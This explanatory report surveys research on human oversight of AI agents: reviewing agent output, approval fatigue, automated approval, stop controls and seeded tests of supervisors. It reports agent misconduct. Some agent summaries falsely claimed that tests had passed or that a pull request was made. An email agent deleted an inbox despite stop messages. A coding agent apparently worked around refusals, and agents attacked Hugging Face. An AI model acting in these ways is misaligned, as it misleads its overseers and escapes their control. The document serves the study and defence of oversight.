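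In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the order contained only two.

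The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

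For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall, they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1 per cent) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary one.

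The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers, so the new interface helped them find errors sooner but not more often. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the old one. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just statistically significant.

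The interface's green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick if the trace recorded it as complete, even when it wasn't. Hossain and colleagues' monitor instead records the agent's actions and ignores the agent's description of them.

### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied people reviewing finished code. They gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each, with help from a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it had a visible defect that failed the supplied checks and a comment that exposed the problem. In the rest, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic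 functions.

Participants readily identified the visible defects, though the paper doesn't report a detection rate. They had to make the checks pass before moving on, so these tasks are weak evidence of how well people find errors without help. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

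In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to look for mistakes. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the defect made it ignore refunds. A participant could have exposed the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have seemed just as sensible but would not have revealed it.

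Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down:

| Stage | Cases that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check. The first stage had the lowest success rate, at 56 per cent, while each later stage succeeded in about 87 per cent of the cases that reached it. If every participant had checked a relevant risk and the later stages had kept the same success rates, participants would have fixed about 65 per cent of the defects.

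Participants fixed or at least recognised the defects in about 32 of the 71 defective programs, or 45 per cent, so they often lacked even the skill needed for a veto. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

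Success also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed a defect involving refunds, but only one of 12 fixed one that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore applies to these six defects, not to agents' code in general.

A visible failure may make people check the next task more carefully, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so the contrast is only suggestive. Participants' success rate also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after they saw how their earlier solutions had done. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often when they did check.

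### The agent's account of its work

Reviewing code doesn't reveal everything an agent did while producing it. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords and leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

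Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Only 20 per cent of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Without a log, a developer may have to rely on the summary the agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the recorded actions in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in 11. A language model asked to infer the types of action from the summary alone recovered about a fifth of the log, though human readers might do better or worse.

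A summary has to leave out most actions to be much shorter than the log. But summaries were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a reviewer can't treat a sparse summary as a warning sign.

Some summaries also contained claims the log didn't support. One stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code, but the log contained no command to create one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how common such claims are, because they used a language model to judge them and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human's on a sample of 99.

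They also compared summaries with the plans that agents had stated beforehand. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent did. The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading or writing. Even so, a developer who checks the summary against the plan may find that they match even though the agent did something else.

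A summary can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it isn't sound evidence that the work is correct. The reviewer needs the output of a test run to check a claim that the tests passed, and needs to open the attachment to check a claim that the auditor received only totals.

### From simulated tasks to real approvals

Reviewers need to be able to see what the agent is doing and have the skill to judge it. A better screen can show a missing fact, such as where report.csv came from, but it helps less when the reviewer has to think of the right test, as with the refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could point out untested requirements, but have not tried this themselves.

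Real users may do better than the participants in these studies because they know what they asked for and have more to lose. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they had put in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes. But real users also have other work to attend to, which could make them do worse.

The results also depend on the agents tested. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final study, and Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor with two much smaller models. Newer agents may make fewer obvious mistakes. If so, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably resemble the silent defects, which participants usually missed.

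The largest difference between these studies and ordinary use is probably how often something is wrong. Half of the requests in the four-screen study were harmful, as were half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study. Harmful actions should be much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when those problems are rare.

When harmful requests are rare, careful review also takes more time and blocks more harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers perform as they did in the four-screen study. For about every 3,200 requests, replacing the conventional prompt with the linked screen would stop one more harmful request, but reviewers would also refuse about 190 more harmless ones and spend roughly 15 more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for requests that might do serious damage,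 but software would first have to separate those from the rest.

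## Approving an AI agent's actions: volume, speed and pressure to say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. Either figure could come from attentive users of a good agent or from people who approve prompts without reading them.

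Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, and a user refuses 7 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps because the agent has chosen a clumsy method. The user's approval rate is 92.9 per cent if they catch every harmful action and 93.0 per cent if they catch none. Harmful actions are too rare to change the approval rate noticeably, so nobody can tell from it whether users are stopping them.

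The figures also cover only the actions that produce a prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. Someone who lets most actions run and steps in when something looks odd may be supervising more closely than someone who answers every prompt, but their approval rate would not show this.

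### Reviewers who approve more over time

Changes in the same people's decisions over time are more informative than a single approval rate. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposals to merge code) from AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews came from public software projects over about seven months in 2025.

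Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had gained. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of pull requests in the first group and 42.4 per cent in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. In the remaining reviews, people only commented. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The change was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approval rising from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less approving and the rest did not change.

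Reviewers may have approved more because the code got better. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that general improvement in the agents was not the main cause. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, and so received better code.

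In January, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of those written by people in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's, so they hadn't simply become more lenient towards everyone. They may have stopped looking closely at agents' code, but that code may also have improved.

Workload is another possible explanation. The median time between an agent opening a pull request and a reviewer responding rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is probably waiting, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval.

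Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it can't show that they let more bad code through.

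In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6 per cent of 107 software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Knowing the risks may not prevent this. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not.

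### More requests than people can read

In the four-screen study, people caught more harmful requests with one screen than with the other three, and their median decision on that screen took 33 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer working without a break would handle about 109 requests an hour. The real limit is probably lower, because the mean decision time is usually longer than the median. Keeping a third of each hour free, so that urgent requests don't wait in a queue, would reduce the number to about 73.

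A single agent can use up that capacity. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users facing hundreds of prompts in a session. Answering 300 prompts at 33 seconds each would take 2 hours 45 minutes, which could easily be longer than doing the job by hand. Some users respond by switching the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports of file problems that the paper examined, users had let the agent act without asking.

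In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company where output outgrew review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year "2×" target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 they had roughly done so.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle on average.

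| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the number of pull requests also tripled, these percentages understate the growth in code that no person reviewed. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the firm later had 310. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore doing more careful review in total but covering a smaller share of the work.

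The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a limited capacity for careful review and handled the extra requests by approving them. However, some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading. The firm also began approving some pull requests automatically, so the fall in human review was partly company policy.

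Reviewers also did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written with AI received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. But the extra volume seems to have reduced scrutiny of all code.

The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But that measure leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, and a security hole can stay open for years. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people no longer looked for. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so its managers could see the gain in output without seeing the loss of human review.

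### Deadlines, mandates and the cost of refusing

A target like this gives reviewers a reason to approve. Blocking a colleague's pull request lowers the colleague's count, and the time an engineer spends explaining the objection doesn't add to their own. He et al. didn't ask reviewers about their motives and couldn't separate the target's direct effect from other changes at the firm, so their results don't show that pressure caused the silent approvals.

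Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* provide the best direct evidence on deadlines. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything", then testing the result and shipping it. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. In the survey, 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But 30.8 per cent said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects, so having an employer can also encourage caution. These are self-reports, and nobody measured how many harmful actions people approved under a deadline.

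Employers have pressured staff to use AI. He et al. cite the e-commerce firm Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) describes reports that Meta encouraged staff to use its own agent platform while easing off an earlier push to maximise their AI use. These cases all concern pressure to use AI, and an employee could comply while still refusing an agent's bad requests.

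There is even less evidence on what happens to employees who refuse. Neither He and colleagues nor the interview study measured whether refusing an agent's action harmed anyone's pay, appraisal or standing. The reasons to expect an effect come from other settings, such as naviHealth's reported length-of-stay targets, and from calculations like the payment clerk's, in which a penalty for false alarms led to more misses.

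He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. Firms should also decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Someone would then at least have to defend the decision to skip review, instead of each reviewer choosing what not to read.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals. Such runs are weak evidence of carelessness, though, when most requests are harmless. A user who approves 97 per cent of prompts has about a 22 per cent chance of approving any given 50 in a row, even if they make each decision carefully and independently. If managers treated every long run as a fault, reviewers could protect themselves by occasionally refusing something harmless.

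### Ways to reduce the number of prompts

Wang, Li and Tian compare several ways to ask people less often in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026):

- **Approving a plan** replaces many decisions with one. The agent may depart from the plan, though, and the person has then approved something it didn't do.
- **Always allowing** a kind of action removes later prompts for it, but can cover far more than the user expects. Permission to run one sort of script may include scripts that the agent hasn't written yet.
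- **A sandbox**, an isolated environment, lets the agent act freely within limits. This works only if someone has set the limits correctly, and an agent that has to send email or change a live database needs access beyond them.
- **Screening by risk** sends only suspicious actions to the person. Its weakness is that a harmful action that looks ordinary goes ahead unseen.

Users can also write standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with two alternatives in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond it.

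One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated screening | User-written rules |
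|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the task | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The standing rules worked worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up that day, so this choice was reasonable.

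It is less clear why the people who wrote rules approved so many of the requests that reached them. Their "never" rules had removed some actions that they would probably have refused, which would raise the approval rate for the rest. But this can explain at most part of the difference, because even if every automatically blocked action counts as a refusal, they approved 133 of 245, or 54 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided everything. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel that they had already been careful, but Yan didn't test this.

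The screening model sent participants all seven actions that went beyond the task, so a person had approved every one that went ahead in that group. Cutting prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably better at refusing.

Participants asked to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each decision, a quarter of the 33 seconds in the four-screen study. They had little reason to take longer, since the day was simulated and nobody's money or messages were at risk. Some of the approvals may also have been deliberate. In every group, at least 84 per cent of people asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, although the task didn't require it. Reading private messages is harder to excuse, yet people who wrote rules approved it 74 per cent of the time when asked.

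Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group only. The gap between the rules group and the group that approved every action was similar among the original participants. The gap between the rules group and the automated screening group was no longer statistically reliable in the full sample after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how much they blocked.

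### How often automated approval is wrong

Anthropic lets an AI reviewer approve Claude Code's actions in place of the user, and by August 2026 this was the default on most of its plans. In the company's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also leave out any that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

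These error rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6, twice the estimate for people using the linked screen in the four-screen study. The two tests used different actions, so this doesn't establish that the software outperforms people. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who knows what they meant might judge consent more accurately.

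Anthropic says automated approval is not a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. In its August post, it also claims that automated approval "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Both statements could be true, because manual review in practice may mean clicking through prompts without reading them carefully. Anthropic has a commercial interest in automated approval, since it sells the product and its users get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask.

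Automated screening could help most by giving people fewer requests to read, with a larger share of them harmful. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the automated reviewer performs as it did in Anthropic's tests. It would block about 48 actions, of which about eight would be harmful. If a firm sent those 48 to a person, they would take 26 minutes to read at 33 seconds each, compared with 92 hours for all 10,000. One in six would be harmful instead of one in 1,000, which should make it easier for the person to stay alert.

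The other two harmful actions would run without a prompt, so the user would have no right to approve or reject them. The user could only try to interrupt the agent or reverse the result.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while the agents were working. Whether such an intervention has any effect depends on where the stop acts.

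Summer Yue's stop messages went to the same language model that was deleting her email. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* quotes the agent's message that it would "trash EVERYTHING" older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. She could read this plan and object before the agent had finished, but her objection was just more text for the model to process. Ending the program on her computer worked because it did not depend on how the model responded.

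Afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent said it would add her request as a permanent rule. It wrote the rule to a memory file that survives compaction. This makes the agent less likely to lose the instruction, but the model still has to follow it. She had originally asked for suggestions, which required only permission to read the mail. If the surrounding software had not let the agent delete anything, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm.

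Refusing a single action may not stop an agent either. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner thought it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still following them. Users often want an agent to look for another route after a refusal. But someone who refuses access to a password file may mean that the agent shouldn't use the password at all, and current approval prompts seldom let them say so.

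A user can therefore stop an agent more reliably through a control outside the model, such as one that ends the program or withdraws its access to an account. The control also has to be within reach, which Yue's was not. Yan suggests a short countdown before each reversible action, so the user can cancel it without having to approve every action.

None of these controls helps until somebody knows that an agent needs to be stopped. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) discusses an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

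## Testing whether an override right works

An organisation can find out whether its supervisors would stop a harmful action without waiting for a real one. The figure it is most likely to have already is the override rate, the share of actions that supervisors refuse or stop. Suppose two supervisors each review 10,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are harmful, and each refuses 700.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
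|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused, out of 100 | 90 | 7 |
| Harmless actions refused, out of 9,900 | 610 | 693 |
| Override rate | 7% | 7% |

Supervisor B does no better than someone who refuses 7 per cent of actions at random, but the two override rates are identical.

An auditor could tell A and B apart by checking a random sample of the actions each approved. About 1 per cent of B's approvals were harmful, compared with 0.1 per cent of A's. A sample of 300 of B's approvals would contain about three harmful actions on average, with a 5 per cent chance of containing none. The auditor also has to recognise harm that the supervisor missed, and by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

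### Feeling careful, looking careful and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things an organisation might measure. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they can be seen doing, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a defect the researchers planted. High scores on the first two don't guarantee the third, since many participants checked the code, felt confident and still missed the defect.

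A bank can survey its reviewers to learn about perceived oversight, or analyse its approval logs to learn about behavioural oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes using such logs together with planted errors. The draft describes a standard record of what a financial firm's AI agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits.

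The draft sorts agents into tiers by how much they do on their own. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In tier T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Approval prompts alone don't qualify an agent for T2. If the logs show that people consistently approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings.

The evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen names the resource that the action will affect. These measures can expose a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds. They are weaker evidence that a slower reviewer is careful, because someone can open a request and then do something else. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes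 on tasks where they missed it, but they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. Hsu and colleagues write that research is still needed on which log patterns indicate careful review.

### Designing a seeded test

A seeded test directly measures whether oversight is effective. The organisation places a known bad action among real ones, blocks it from taking effect, and sees whether the supervisor catches it.

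One of the agents in Hsu and colleagues' draft investigates alerts about possible money laundering and recommends how to handle each one, and a human analyst decides. To test the analyst, a bank could alter the agent's report on a suspicious account to describe a series of cash deposits as salary. The report should look like any other, and the error should resemble mistakes the agent has made before. The analyst also needs a fair chance of finding the error, in this case by opening the transaction history. If an expert with plenty of time can't find it, the test can't show whether analysts are paying attention.

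The software has to block the test recommendation even if the analyst approves it, so that the alert stays open for someone to handle on its true facts. Hsu and colleagues specify that test proposals should be benign as well as wrong, which limits the damage if the block fails. For example, a test payment could go to another of the bank's own accounts. The bank must also intercept any action that follows when an analyst catches the error. Otherwise, an analyst who correctly escalates the case could cause a colleague to freeze a real customer's account.

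Each bad case should have a harmless counterpart, such as a similar account where the deposits really are salary. An analyst who refuses both hasn't detected the error. With both kinds of case, the bank can calculate sensitivity and the criterion to tell whether its analysts need better information or are too reluctant to refuse.

Frequent tests produce results sooner, but they also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure, because people look harder for things they expect to find. An analyst who reviews 100 alerts a day will take 20 tests in 20 working days at one test per 100 alerts. At one test per 1,000, which may be closer to how often real harm occurs, the same 20 tests would take 200 working days.

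In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. A later experiment suggested that they improved because targets seemed more frequent rather than because they received feedback.

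Seeded tests may therefore improve supervision as well as measure it. But the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue. If a bank stops testing after a good quarter, its analysts may become less vigilant. The bank could check for this by varying the rate of testing from month to month and seeing whether the catch rate changes. Analysts should know that tests take place, but not when or how many.

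### What a run of catches proves

A supervisor who catches 20 planted errors out of 20 hasn't shown that they catch everything. Someone whose true catch rate is p will catch n in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tests, the bound is about 0.86. A supervisor who misses one harmful action in seven would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score.

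| Result | Lower bound on the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 19 out of 20 | 78% |
| 20 out of 20 | 86% |
| 59 out of 59 | 95% |
| 299 out of 299 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real harms. Testing an analyst on twenty versions of the salary trick, for example, mostly shows whether the analyst knows that trick.

Small samples are also a poor basis for comparing people. Suppose 50 supervisors all have a true catch rate of 90 per cent and take 20 tests each. About seven of them will miss four or more by chance alone. If a manager sends those seven for retraining, their scores will probably improve next time, even if they learn nothing from it.

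### Threat-image projection at airports

Many airports already run seeded tests. Threat-image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it added one. If it did, the screener checks the bag's X-ray again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

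The scores therefore help identify the better screeners, but they overstate how much screeners catch. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they found of the projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean a screener will detect 90 per cent of real threats.

Distinguishing between individual screeners with a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 tests each. At that reliability, 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 159 tests per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when 82 per cent of screeners had taken fewer. The number grew because average scores had risen, which left smaller differences between screeners.

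Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the scores rose because screeners had improved or because they had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for years. Some images may also have been too easy. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that some look artificial, and Buser and colleagues cite a finding that screeners at one airport considered about a third of them unrealistic.

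The airport's system also didn't measure false alarms. It counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers should have taken out. A screener could therefore score high by being perceptive or by pressing the button at the slightest doubt. Systems that show complete pre-recorded bags can include harmless ones, and so measure both detections and false alarms.

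### A measure for each condition

A seeded test shows that a supervisor missed something but not why. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring that can help explain a miss: the information has to be available, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the money-laundering test, an analyst who couldn't open the transaction history needs different software, while one who read it and thought the deposits looked normal needs training.

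The organisation can also measure each of the six conditions separately.

| Condition | Measure | A result that would reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | The distribution of response times, compared with the time available | One drill in five ends after the payment has left the bank |
| Observability | Answers to questions about the system's state while the task is paused | Analysts know what the agent has just done but not what it will do next |
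| Retained skill | Performance on cases handled without the system | Analysts working unaided miss twice as many suspicious accounts as they did a year ago |
| Headroom | Utilisation at the busiest time | Analysts are busy 33% of the day but 89% of the hour after opening |
| Organisational backing | Time from a stop order to the system's last action | The engineer on call waits 20 minutes for a manager's consent |
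| Freedom from penalties | What happened to people whose interventions proved unnecessary | Contractors who stopped a job got fewer shifts afterwards |

Drills should count people who never respond as late rather than leave them out. For agents that ask for help, Hsu and colleagues propose recording how long the person takes to acknowledge the request, how long the person takes to be competently in control, and what happens during the delay. A person who clicks "I'm here" after 10 seconds may need another four minutes to understand the problem.

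To see whether supervisors miss more when they are busiest, the organisation should run some of its seeded tests at those times.

To measure backing, the organisation has to record the time from the stop order to the system's last action, since a system can keep going after the order, as Summer Yue's agent did. A drill on a copy of the system should involve the people who would actually be on duty, including at night.

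Penalties are harder to measure because there may be only a few unnecessary interventions to study. The organisation can ask people who intervened unnecessarily, in confidence, how managers reacted. It can also compare their later appraisals, shifts and contract renewals with those of similar colleagues. If it finds no unnecessary interventions, people may be waiting for too much evidence before they intervene.

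These measures help locate a weak point, but they can't establish that the whole override works. To test the whole override, the organisation needs an occasional unannounced drill that runs from the first sign of trouble until the system has stopped.

### Gaming the tests

Once test scores matter, people have reasons to raise them without supervising any better. Analysts can warn each other about this month's test. If managers judge analysts on review times and edits, analysts can leave requests open longer and make trivial edits. If managers punish analysts for failing to catch a test but ignore false alarms, analysts can protect themselves by refusing more requests of every kind.

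Institutions and vendors also have an incentive to seek a favourable classification for their agents, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. Their draft therefore distinguishes between claims a firm has only asserted, claims it has tested itself, and claims an independent assessor has tested. An outside assessor would still need the firm's own approval logs to judge whether its reviewers were really reviewing.

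A firm can make gaming harder by having someone outside the team write the cases and by retiring those that nearly everyone catches. It should also be careful about using the results against individuals, since few reviewers will take enough tests for a fair individual score. Hsu and colleagues say that both log measures and seeded tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse.

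### What testing costs

Suppose a bank wants to test each of 20 analysts on 100 bad cases and 100 harmless counterparts. At five minutes a case, the analysts would spend 333 hours on the tests, and someone would first have to write the cases. Measuring the group as a whole takes much less work. If each analyst reviewed three bad cases and the group caught all 60, the lower bound on its average catch rate would be 95 per cent.

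Results also go out of date. In the examples in Hsu and colleagues' draft, a claim about an agent lasts for one month or until a material change, such as a new model or tool. An analyst who takes 20 tests a month could not get a reliable individual score in that time, but a team's combined results could be useful. A bank that can't test every approval could start with those that would let an agent do something irreversible.

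### Harms that no test represents

A test set contains only the harms that somebody thought to include. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX, for example, left out the false warnings that crews later faced.

Practice at spotting familiar harms may not help people spot others. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Searching for letters is much simpler than judging an agent's actions, so the result may not apply directly. Hsu and colleagues consider it an open question whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

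An organisation can get some evidence of how well supervisors catch unfamiliar harms by keeping a few kinds of harm out of its regular tests and scoring supervisors' first encounter with them separately. Near misses at other firms are a good source of such harms. Suppose supervisors catch 95 per cent of familiar harms and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar harms make up a tenth of the total, supervisors catch 87.5 per cent overall. But if that tenth would cause half of the damage, they prevent only 57.5 per cent of the damage.

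Some harms will be too unusual even for this. No catch rate can justify relying on a supervisor to stop them, so the organisation has to limit the damage in other ways, such as withholding access the agent doesn't need or making its actions reversible.
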